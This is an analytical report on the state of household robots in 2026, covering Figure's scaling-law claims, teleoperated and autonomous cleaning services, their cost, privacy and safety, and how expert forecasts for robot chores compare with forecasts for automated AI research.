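Figure trained four models of the same size on nested portions of Index, with the largest portion eight times the size of the smallest, and kept the later training the same. It measured each model's loss, the error in predicting a robot's next movements on data held back from training. The loss fell smoothly each time the data doubled. Figure also predicted the loss of the largest run from the smaller ones before training it. The prediction missed by 0.54% of the difference in loss across the whole range.

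Predicting the result beforehand is good practice, because almost any four points will fit some curve afterwards. But an eightfold range is only three doublings, and Figure would like to use the law to justify far larger training runs. The company has committed $3.5 billion of computing to training Helix, according to 腾讯科技.

Loss is also only an indirect measure of whether a robot can finish chores. It is an average over many movements, most of them easy, while the success of a chore may depend on the half-second in which the robot grips a corner of the duvet. Lower loss usually goes with better performance, but the scaling law doesn't show how many more chores a robot would finish for a given drop in loss.

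To raise its success rate from 56% to 90%, Helix 2.5 would have to cut its failure rate from about 44% to 10%. The amount of data this would take depends heavily on how much each doubling of the data reduces failures. If each doubling removed a third of them, Figure would need about 12 times as much data, which it could probably collect. If each doubling removed only a tenth, it would need around 16,000 times as much.

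Figure could test this by running all four models in new homes and reporting how many chores each one finished. A better test would be to publish a predicted success rate for a larger model before running its trials. Including a harder chore, such as loading a dishwasher, would show whether the same relationship holds for harder work.

Figure's peers say the model can't generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the 237 chores the robot finished in homes it had never entered, unless Figure's numbers are wrong. The narrower claim that the model can't generalise to new chores is easier to defend, since Figure has not shown Helix 2.5 doing a chore without first fine-tuning it for that chore.

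### Who checks the results

Figure chose the homes, chores and objects, ran the trials and scored them. Gulf News notes that the results have not been independently peer reviewed. The strict rules make the results more credible than a promotional video, and a company trying only to impress people would be unlikely to choose a test its robot failed 44% of the time. But Figure could have picked three chores that suit its robot while still following its own rules.

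In an independent test, the organisers would choose the homes and keep the objects secret until the day of the test. Every company's robot would attempt the same chores, and the organisers would publish all the attempts. This would be expensive, and companies would have to lend out robots that might do badly in public.

The BEHAVIOR challenge offers academic researchers a cheaper alternative. It gives every entrant the same long household chores in simulated homes, so researchers can compare models fairly and run far more trials than anyone could in rented houses. But because the homes are simulated, a high score would not show how well the same model would handle a real duvet.

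## Household robots sold or hired out in 2026

Figure had to rent homes to test its robots in. By December 2026, a few other companies were sending robots into customers' homes or taking orders. With most of these robots, a person in another building still does much of the work.

### Neo, on order since 2025

1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, opened orders for its humanoid robot Neo in late October 2025. Neo costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, with a refundable $200 deposit. Market Business News reports that the company plans to start deliveries in the United States in 2026, supply subscribers later and expand to other countries from 2027.

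It isn't clear that any household has received a Neo. In July, Mielnik (2026) expected the robot to reach American homes at the end of the year (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). On 9 October, Mchunu (2026) still described it as available for pre-order (*1X NEO Review (2026)*). SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* says a factory in California is already making the robots, but writes about the first owners in the future tense. Neither news of a delivery nor an owner's review seems to have appeared by early December.

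The available accounts of Neo at work are therefore old. In one of the first press tests, according to SMARTmania, the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled all these movements. Fortune likewise reports that Neo did nothing autonomously in a Wall Street Journal reporter's test.

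1X has since improved the hardware. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes new hands that sense touch, control their force and resist water, which many kitchen chores require. Vargas adds that Neo still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

The first owners will get a robot that does only basic tasks on its own, with cooking blocked entirely. For unfamiliar tasks, they can book a session in which a 1X employee steers the robot. Owners can also use a headset to steer it themselves from anywhere in the world, although this doesn't spare them the work of doing the chore.

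### Tau's remote cleaners

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, hires out humanoids instead of selling them. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that the service opened in late July 2026, when Tau had eight humanoids and was using most of them for development. The robots vacuum, wipe surfaces, empty the rubbish and clear clutter. One operator controls each robot from Tau's premises while AI helps with balance and motor control, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*.

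Reports price Tau's home-cleaning service at either $30 or $60 an hour. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) explains that one robot costs $30 and two cost $60. Tau later began sending two as a rule. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a test by MIT Technology Review, gives $60 for a weekly visit by two robots and $100 for a single visit. In December, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) still quoted $30 an hour but said that two robots usually come, so $30 is best understood as the price per robot. Visits now last up to three hours, and Tau's website also lists Los Angeles.

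A reporter for MIT Technology Review booked a visit from Tau's robot without at first saying they were a journalist. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment, and didn't charge for the visit. The second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

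Another customer told Reuters, according to the Greek news site Newsit, that the robot sprayed and wiped a surface fairly well but did less well on the bath. Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist, had said at the launch that he would be "very surprised" if the robots did anything close to a useful job. They appear to do somewhat better than he expected when a person controls them.

How much these robots can do alone is much less certain. Tau says its robots can vacuum and mop without help, but making beds and folding laundry require an operator to perform the motions for the robot to copy. Loading the dishwasher and cleaning the toilet also require an operator. Menow's *Ces robots font le ménage chez de vrais clients* says the operator can let the robot do a task alone and then take over again. Without figures for how often that happens, a clean apartment doesn't show how capable the robot's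 software is.

### Other robots that have reached homes

Gatsby, another San Francisco start-up, makes a much bolder claim: it says its robot cleaned a customer's home in May 2026 with no live operator. The cleaning took about three hours, and Gatsby charged $150. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* lists dishes, floors, beds and laundry folding among the jobs Gatsby built the robot to do. If it can do all of these jobs without an operator in an unfamiliar home, Gatsby is well ahead of Figure, whose robot finished 56% of its trials on three simpler chores four months later. One visit can't establish that, and the claim needs an independent check.

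Weave sells a more limited product, Isaac 0, which folds laundry but doesn't wash or dry it, for $7,999 or $450 a month. Sacra's *Weave as Managed Robotics Service* notes that the price also covers installation, weekly model updates and remote help when the robot gets stuck. At the monthly price, a household that folds five loads a week would pay about $21 a load.

The Gadgeteer (2026) mentions reports that China's X Square Robot sends robots into homes alongside human cleaners for about $7. In June, a Wuhan company, Hubei Giga World Robot, announced it would place 100 of its SeeLight S1 humanoids in ordinary households for free, starting in the third quarter of 2026. The company's promotional video shows the robot cooking eggs, loading a washing machine and hanging out laundry, according to People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026).

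Testing the same robot in a hundred households could provide evidence that promotional videos can't, especially if the company published the failures. It is unclear whether the trial has begun.

Dreame, a Chinese maker of robot vacuums, introduced Echo S1, a one-armed laundry robot, at a Berlin trade show in September. The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’* says it sorts garments by fabric and colour, chooses a programme, loads and unloads the washer, and puts the clothes away. Sorting is a useful addition because the other laundry demonstrations lacked it, but the article calls the machine an early experiment and gives no success rate.

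### Why remote control isn't automation

With a teleoperated robot, a person still does the cleaning, but remotely. Two Tau robots need two operators for every hour they work, and Tau also requires an adult to stay at home throughout. Having a human cleaner do the same apartment would take less labour and probably less time.

The arrangement can still make business sense. Customers may prefer not to have a cleaner in the house, and an operator doesn't have to travel between jobs. Hindustan Times reports that some companies already use workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of partly autonomous delivery vehicles. Tau's operators work in San Francisco, so $30 has to cover an hour of local wages as well as the robot and its transport.

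Remote cleaning gradually becomes automated as each operator looks after more robots. If each robot needs a person half the time, one operator can handle at most two. The laundromat trial of Weave's robot implies a share of 8%, which would raise the limit to about 12. The real number would be lower because several robots may need help at once.

To get there, Tau needs the training data it collects on each visit. According to *Tau Robotics*, a page by Pebblebed, one of the company's investors, the robot records video from its head and wrists along with its joint positions, forces and balance. Tau stores these with the operator's commands so a model can learn which movement a skilled person chose in each situation.

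Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November. Each took an hour and used one or two robots, which gives a few hundred hours of data. Physical Intelligence used about 400 hours of data from mobile robots, plus much other data, to train the model it tested in unfamiliar homes. Tau's collection is therefore large enough to be useful but small by the industry's standards.

Another San Francisco company, Asimov, collects such data by sending human cleaners who wear sensors. The first three-hour visit is free, and later visits cost from $10 an hour. Presumably the first recording of a home is valuable enough to cover the cleaner's wages, or investors are covering them for now.

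### What the cameras keep

Customers give these services footage of their homes as well as money. Tau records every visit continuously, and customers can't opt out. It trains its models on the original video, including unblurred faces, and keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks Tau to delete it. Deleting the footage doesn't undo any training already done on it. Tau says it records no sound, doesn't use facial recognition and doesn't sell personal information.

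1X gives owners more control. Its employees can connect to the robot only when the owner has scheduled a session and given them access, and lights on the robot's head change colour while they are connected. The company promises to blur people and lets owners mark rooms as off limits. It also says Neo will work for owners who don't share data. But its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) quotes the remark.

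Some of the loss of privacy comes from the chore itself. Tau's robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, but many customers want a robot so that they don't have to clean the toilet. Blurring faces in the video still leaves letters on the table legible. A robot that needed no operator would not require a stranger to see into the home, but its maker might still want the video.

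### What $499 a month has to buy

Neo's $499 monthly fee would pay for about 17 hours with one of Tau's robots, but Tau admits its machines are slower and less capable than a human cleaner, so a human cleaner's rate is a better comparison. Cleaners in San Francisco charge about $85 an hour on average, according to Angi figures reported by Newsit. At that rate, $499 buys 5.9 hours a month, so to match a cleaner's value for money, Neo would have to do as much useful work each week as a cleaner does in about 80 minutes.

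By the same figures, a Tau robot at $30 an hour is cheaper than a person only if it works at more than 35% of a person's speed. Many household robots are slower than that.

Low speed matters less for a robot that stays in the home. If Neo took five times as long as a person, it would need to run for about an hour a day, and Mchunu gives its battery life as about four hours. Failures take up more of the owner's time. If a chore would take the owner 20 minutes, the robot would save that time when it succeeded, but after a failure the owner would have to do the chore anyway and spend, say, another 10 minutes clearing up.

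| Success rate | Average time saved per attempt | Attempts a month to save 5.9 hours | Failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 6.8 minutes | 52 | 23 |
| 75% | 12.5 minutes | 28 | 7 |
| 90% | 17 minutes | 21 | 2 |
| 95% | 18.5 minutes | 19 | 1 |

At a 56% success rate, the robot could in theory be worth its fee, but few people would keep a machine that left them a mess to deal with five times a week. If it succeeded less than one time in three, it would take up more of the owner's time than it saved. If the owner has to watch it work, even a 95% success rate may save no time.

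The calculation also values the owner's time at a professional cleaner's rate. Sacra's *Household robots must replace paid hours* compares Neo's subscription with the $10,000 to $12,000 a year that some households already spend on housekeeping, about twice the subscription's yearly cost. Most households don't spend that much on housekeeping, so they couldn't save as much money by subscribing.

### After the chore works once

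A robot strong enough for housework can also hurt someone. Neo's soft body and 30-kilogram weight reduce the danger, but it could still injure a toddler or a dog if it fell over. Tau limits its risk by requiring an adult at home and refusing jobs that involve ladders, biohazards or medication. An owner who wants the housework done while everyone is out can't rely on having an adult there.

Robots also wear out, because every movement bends the wires in their joints and the wires eventually break. Reflex, a Brooklyn robotics company, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, which would take 3.8 years at one bend a second for four hours a day. Buying Neo for $20,000 costs less than subscribing only after 40 months, so a buyer needs the robot to last nearly that long without expensive repairs. A bigger battery would let the robot work longer between charges but make it heavier and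 less safe in a fall.

Tau absorbed the cost when its equipment overheated, but someone who owns a robot has to arrange the repair and do the chores in the meantime. Liability is also more complicated for an owner. If Neo scalds a visitor, the cause might be 1X's model, a 1X employee controlling it through a headset, or the owner steering it from work, so the household would need a reliable record of who was in control. Public authorities are only starting to collect information on such risks. KQED reports that a county official proposed permits for humanoids partly to track fires and other safety problems.

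### Cheaper robots, few of them doing chores

The hardware is becoming much cheaper. In 2023 a humanoid from Unitree, the Chinese company that makes the bodies of Tau's robots, cost an average of 593,400 yuan (about $82,600). By 2025 the average had fallen 72% to 166,400 yuan, according to Hindustan Times, though some of that drop may reflect sales of smaller models rather than lower prices for the same machine. People surveyed by the Wuhan company considered 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $7,400 to $14,800) acceptable, so prices would still have to fall for many buyers.

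American households may benefit less. China accounted for 97% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. In the week of Tau's launch, the Federal Communications Commission barred new imports of Chinese-made humanoids because of security flaws. Tau can keep its existing robots but may struggle to get more.

Robots have become cheaper, but they still do little housework. Counterpoint, a research firm, found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research. The Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT rents out humanoids with an operator from about $517 a day. It took more than 5,500 orders in three months, but early customers wanted the robots for company parties, shop promotions and livestreams.

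Robot vacuums, by contrast, already sell widely for home use. Dreame alone shipped 1.5 million in the first quarter, or about 12 a minute, more than Tau's entire fleet at launch. Sacra attributes the success of the Roomba, an early robot vacuum, to a price of a few hundred dollars and a single job that required little change in people's habits. Mistakes also matter less in vacuuming, because the robot doesn't have to grip anything, has little to drop, and can pick up missed crumbs on its next run.

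Tau says its humanoids can do two chores without help, vacuuming and mopping, which disc-shaped robots also do. A humanoid can move a chair out of the way first, which a disc-shaped robot can't, but the cheaper disc-shaped robots already clean most floors well enough.

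## What experts and forecasters predicted about the order

Since 2016 a research project called AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do various tasks and jobs, including folding laundry, proving theorems and working as an AI researcher. The researchers expected machines to fold laundry long before they could do either of the other two.

### What AI researchers predicted

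For the first survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) questioned 352 researchers in May and June 2016, all of whom had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). Each answered only some of the questions, and about 30 people gave estimates for laundry and for mathematics. Some gave the years by which a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being possible, and others gave the probability that it would be possible by certain fixed years. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the combined forecast.

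The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was much larger, with 2,778 respondents and around 250 estimates for each task. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of choosing to. A physical task could therefore count as feasible before a robot that does it is on sale or even exists.

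| What the machine has to do | 50% date, 2016 survey | 50% date, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | About 2022 | By 2033 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | – | 2040 |
| Study a given machine-learning question and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | – | 2042 |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals, and come up with the theorems | About 2060 | 2045 |
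| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | – | 2050 |
| Do the whole job of an AI researcher | 2096 to 2140 | Between 2050 and 2116 |

The 2016 range for AI researchers comes from grouping respondents by where they earned their first degree. The median was 80 years for Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America. The 2023 range comes from the position of AI researcher in the paper's chart of milestones, after the open mathematics problem and before the automation of all human jobs.

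Forecasts of when robots will fold laundry have moved later over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, in which the median respondent gave a 55% chance that robots would fold laundry within ten years. Only 16 people answered. A quarter of them put the chance at 27% or lower, and another quarter put it at 90% or higher.

Among people who named years, the typical estimate for automating the AI researcher's job was about 22 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, while the estimate for laundry barely changed. In the paper's peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that the forecast for AI researchers had moved earlier since 2016, while those for the other three occupations, truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, had all moved later.

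AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The title of the announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ends with "sooner than we thought", but the text gives no dates for individual tasks. The survey's respondents answered before nearly all of the research results from 2025 and 2026, so even the newest of these surveys is an outdated guide to what AI researchers now believe.

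### One task against a whole job

Part of the gap between 6 years and 80 or more comes from the wording of the questions. The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every human task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do the same for every occupation. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but in 2023 the answers were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why.

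Respondents as a group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but not to be able to replace AI researchers until after 2050. These forecasts are inconsistent if an AI researcher's job consists entirely of tasks.

Comparing tasks only with tasks avoids this problem. In 2016, respondents still expected machines to do laundry 38 years before they produced publishable mathematics. In 2023, they expected laundry at least nine years before the machine-learning paper. Comparing jobs with jobs gives the same order. In 2016 the medians for surgeons ranged from 31 to 46 years, so respondents expected machines to operate on patients decades before they could do AI research. The wording explains much of the size of the gap, but AI researchers did expect physical work to be automated first.

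The laundry question is also much easier because it covers a single step of one chore, with no setting specified, while the research questions cover whole projects. The wiring task is a fairer comparison for the machine-learning paper, because in both cases the machine gets a one-sentence description and no further help. Respondents put the two tasks only two years apart, at 2040 and 2042. Wiring a house is harder than washing dishes, so respondents would presumably have expected a robot that could wash dishes somewhat earlier.

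A second effect of wording changes the dates but probably not the order, since the surveys average both kinds of answer for laundry and research alike. In 2023, people who named years for given probabilities expected machines to do every task within 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for given years expected it within 34. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year. It combines the questions on tasks and occupations and puts the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

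The respondents may also have overestimated how hard their own work is to automate, because they know its difficulties well and few of them have done manual jobs such as folding clothes. When the 2023 survey asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Erdil's theory predicts that similar jobs will be automated first.

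### What has happened since

The 2022 laundry forecast was too early. At the end of 2026, the robots with published results were still many times slower than a person at folding ordinary clothes. The 2023 definition requires only that a well-funded lab could build a faster one within a year. That might be possible, but several well-funded companies have been trying for more than a year.

The mathematics forecasts were far too late. In 2023, respondents gave an even chance that by 2050 a machine could solve one of a list of long-standing open problems without further human input. GPT-6 Astra did this with two of Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures in 2026. These are arguably less famous than the question's examples, which included the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof addresses a problem that is famous enough, but OpenAI's staff helped the agents produce it.

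AI may not yet have met the milestone on publishable theorems, which respondents expected sooner, in 2045. The Erdős solutions are good enough by Bloom's standard, but the milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems itself, and to do all this routinely. The suspicion that OpenAI's model came up with some of its own questions is not enough to show that AI meets these requirements.

The machine-learning paper is harder to judge. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that a paper by The AI Scientist passed the first round of review at a workshop, but the survey question is about a paper that a leading conference could accept, which is a higher standard. Even so, 2042 looks late given that a system got this far by 2025, though no AI system can yet do the whole job of an AI researcher.

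These researchers were generally decent forecasters. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander credits the 352 experts surveyed with predicting the AI revolution. In 2016 they expected good amateur-level translation and simple Python programs by about 2024, and high-school essays by 2026. Language models could do all three by around those dates or earlier. The researchers made their large errors on the questions that matter most here, where they were too optimistic about the shirt and too pessimistic about the theorem.

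An event that happens before or after its 50% date doesn't prove the forecast wrong. But the 2016 survey gave good reason to expect laundry to come before mathematics, and that order now looks wrong.

### Thirty-nine per cent of the housework

Another survey from 2023 covered only domestic work. On average, 65 AI experts from Britain and Japan expected that within ten years machines would take over about 39% of the time people spend on this work. They gave the highest estimate, 59%, for grocery shopping and the lowest, 21%, for the physical care of children.

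The figure doesn't match any of the three levels of household robot. Ordering groceries online for delivery can remove much of the time spent shopping without a robot entering the house. If machines save a family four of the ten hours it spends on chores each week, it might have bought a robot, or it might have a better shopping app and still fold all its own laundry.

The variation in the experts' answers between chores is more informative. They treated chores as separate problems, not as one problem that a general-purpose robot would solve. Their answers are compatible with homes using separate machines and services, which is how most housework has been automated so far.

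### Current forecasts for research

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. In spring 2026 it asked them when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

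These dates look late compared with the trend in METR's time horizons. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts expected it to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling every seven months. That was roughly the long-run pace, but the 50% horizon has recently doubled about every four months. If the 80% horizon did the same, it would pass six hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours early in 2027.

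The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile, because going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only one and a quarter doublings, yet their median dates leave three to four years for it. They may have expected progress to slow sharply. They may also have doubted that METR could measure an eight-hour result, which is reasonable given how few long tasks it has. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

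This milestone is still only directed research, because people choose the tasks and a program can usually check them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that some tentative extrapolations point to AI completing months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, and that even full automation within the next few years deserves to be taken seriously. A months-long project could be large-scale directed research or an unassisted project, depending on how much help the AI gets. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is ambiguous in the same way.

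*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 agent-workdays for every human workday by November, up from the 3.1 that OpenAI reported for August. The paper describes the leading companies as close to handing all execution of AI research to agents. Execution means work such as writing code and preparing training data, so the claim doesn't cover how soon AI will choose the research questions.

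The institute's panel is far more conservative about the highest level, AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. It would fully automate research in mathematics and AI, but it wouldn't need to be able to do laboratory bench work or household chores.

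Experts on LEAP, the same institute's long-running panel, considered a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030 that included automated research. The original report gave this scenario a 23% probability, a figure that was widely shared, but the institute corrected the wording after criticism. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match. If that prediction came true exactly, the other 77% would have picked a slower scenario.

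### Forecasts for robots, and their makers' deadlines

People who build or study robots tend to give less precise forecasts, such as Goldberg's for automated kitchens and Lee's of five to ten years for full human dexterity. Loading a dishwasher probably requires less dexterity than that, but Lee was talking about laboratories, which are much tidier than kitchens.

| Forecast | Date | Closest level |
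|---|---|---|
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2028 to 2037, by group | Directed research |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | March 2028 | Unclear, possibly only directed research |
| Months-long AI research projects (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*) | Mid-2028 | Directed research or unassisted project |
| Machine-learning paper of conference quality (2023 survey) | 2042 | Unassisted project |
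| Better than top professionals at all non-physical work (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2047 to 2050 | Full research automation, without bench work |
| Folding laundry at a shop worker's speed (2023 survey) | By 2033 | Demonstrated chore, but faster |
| Wiring a new home (2023 survey) | 2040 | Roughly a dependable chore robot, with a harder job |

None of the robot forecasts in the table covers widespread use of chore robots, which depends on prices, repairs and safety rules as well as on what the robots can do.

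Robot makers have a poor record of meeting their own plans. FoldiMate never delivered its folding machine, and by early December there was no sign that 1X had started delivering Neo in 2026 as planned. Moravec's forecast of 2010 for general-purpose robots was also far too early.

However, demonstrations have sometimes come sooner than expected, as with many of Holson's household challenges. Companies keep misjudging the time from a working demonstration to a machine that people can live with.

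OpenAI did better with its research intern, which it had aimed to have by September 2026 and announced that month. But OpenAI also defined what counted as an intern and judged whether it had succeeded. A company that sells household robots can't be the only judge of its product, because customers will notice if the robot hasn't washed the dishes.

### Asking about both at once

The AI Impacts surveys come closest to a direct comparison, because AI researchers were asked both kinds of question in the same way. They were never asked which would come first, though, and few gave dates for both. In 2023 each respondent received four of the 39 tasks. If the allocation was random, only about 20 people would have given dates for both folding laundry and writing a machine-learning paper. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so anyone could check which of the two those people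 expected first.

A better question would compare research and housework at matching levels of capability. One example is whether an AI system will take a research question to an accepted result without help before a robot does the laundry and dishes unattended in nine out of ten attempts in an unfamiliar home. Forecasters would then have to consider both together, and they couldn't predict that machines will do everything by 2047 while also predicting that their own jobs will last into the second half of the century.

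## Whether one has to wait for the other

Forecasting both also means deciding whether one would help bring about the other. If automated research led quickly to household robots, it would arrive only shortly before them. But fully automating research would have to wait for the robots if it required machines with capable hands.

### From faster research to better robots

The argument that robots would soon follow automated research goes like this:

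1. Household robots mainly lack better algorithms, simulators and hardware designs.
2. Finding these is research.
3. Automated research would find them much faster than people can.
4. Household robots would therefore arrive soon after automated research.

Forethought, a research organisation that has worked on the idea since 2025, describes an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots build factories that make more robots, so that physical output grows faster and faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce themselves without people, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They also discuss the case for output doubling every week. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy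 could double its output roughly every year.

The difference would affect how long a household waits for a robot. Suppose factories make 10,000 household robots a year and production doubles as fast as the economy. Reaching 10 million a year takes ten doublings, which is ten years at Binder's rate and ten weeks at the faster one. However, production of a single popular machine could grow faster than the economy.

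A robot that can build a robot factory could presumably do household chores. But Binder's estimate assumes an economy that machines already run, and Forethought's second phase assumes robots that already work without people. An industrial explosion could therefore make dependable chore robots widespread, but the first dependable one has to be developed in the first phase or earlier, while people still do the physical work.

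Some roboticists think robots will soon be able to build other robots. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, argues that if robot models advance as language models have, a robot could assemble copies of itself in less than two years, according to Hindustan Times. Robots still had trouble handling cutlery in 2026, however, and Gajewski's company stands to gain if people believe the forecast.

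### A language model with a paintbrush

General AI models might also shorten the wait by controlling robots directly. In September 2026 Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected GPT-6 Astra to a robot arm with some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Hindustan Times says Astra can teach itself to do this. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Simonian's post on X showed an impressive painting after five iterations. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that the arm cost about $150 and that Astra planned where to start and watched its progress through a camera.

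This was a demonstration with no measured success rate. Painting also allows for small errors, since a brushstroke a few millimetres out of place can still look good.

Robocurve, an independent evaluator, did measure a simpler task, putting a block in a bowl. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%. Astra did much worse at a task more like loading a dishwasher rack. It fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice in 20 tries, according to 虎嗅网, which is apparently describing the same tests and gives Astra's block score as 19 out of 20.

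Nvidia tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, without training it on any robot data. Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The best specialised robot model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%, though Nvidia didn't run it in the same evaluation. Each of Astra's successes cost about $36.40. A simpler setup cost $1.96 per success and scored 66.3%, but took nearly 19 seconds per response, while specialised models respond in milliseconds. If putting one dish in a rack counted as one task, loading 30 dishes would cost almost $60 even with the simpler setup.

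Household chores went much worse. In November the research firm Artificial Analysis had nine general models control a simulated humanoid, giving each model five practice runs per task before testing it in unfamiliar scenes. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they put only five dishes in the rack, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

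Still, general models are improving quickly at this. On the same test, which gives partial credit, the September version of Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0. OpenAI's work on general models evidently helps with robots too, though not yet with household chores such as laundry.

A general model may help robots more by doing engineering work than by controlling them directly. Robocurve used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to develop controls that let Astra adjust the arm's speed and send several commands at once. With the old controls, Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright in five of ten attempts, taking a median of 16.6 minutes. With the new controls, the same model succeeded in all ten, in a median of four minutes, and the AI processing cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. In another project, a researcher gave Astra camera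 footage and movement data from a real robot, and Astra built a matching simulation that other experiments could use.

These examples support the idea that AI can speed up robotics research. They give less support to the first premise, that household robots are held back mostly by a lack of research.

### Steps that take clock time

Against the optimistic argument, sceptics point out that some of the work is physical:

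1. A household robot needs real-world trials, parts, factories and safety tests.
2. Faster research does little to shorten these steps.
3. Automated research would therefore bring household robots forward by only part of the wait.

Real homes and workplaces expose problems that nobody thought to simulate. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost every surface but had trouble with one very high-friction carpet, after which the company bought a lot of carpets. Some older robots from Agility Robotics occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position. A simulator would have reproduced that fault only if its designers had already known about it.

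Amdahl's law applies here as it does to laboratory work. Suppose a dependable chore robot is ten years away, research accounts for half of that time, and the rest is physical work that has to be done separately. If research becomes ten times faster, the five years of research shrink to half a year, but the five years of physical work remain:

5 ÷ 10 + 5 = 5.5 years

The result depends heavily on how much of the path is research, which nobody knows.

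| Research's share of the ten years | Research twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 years | 8.2 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 7.5 years | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 6 years | 2.8 years | 2 years |

The tenfold speed-up is also unlikely to begin today. If automated research arrives four years into the ten-year path, six years remain, three of them research. The speed-up cuts those three years to 0.3, so the robot arrives after 7.3 years. Automated research still comes first, but by 3.3 years instead of six.

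However, physical work can often be sped up or reduced. The wires in Reflex's robots would need years of ordinary use to reach the company's target of 20 million bends, but a test machine that bent them ten times a second would finish in 23 days. Companies can also run many trials at once. One Californian robotics executive told Hindustan Times that 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube gains videos. A better design might also need fewer trials. But it is hard to rush building a new factory or finding a fault that takes years to appear, like the one with Agility's chip.

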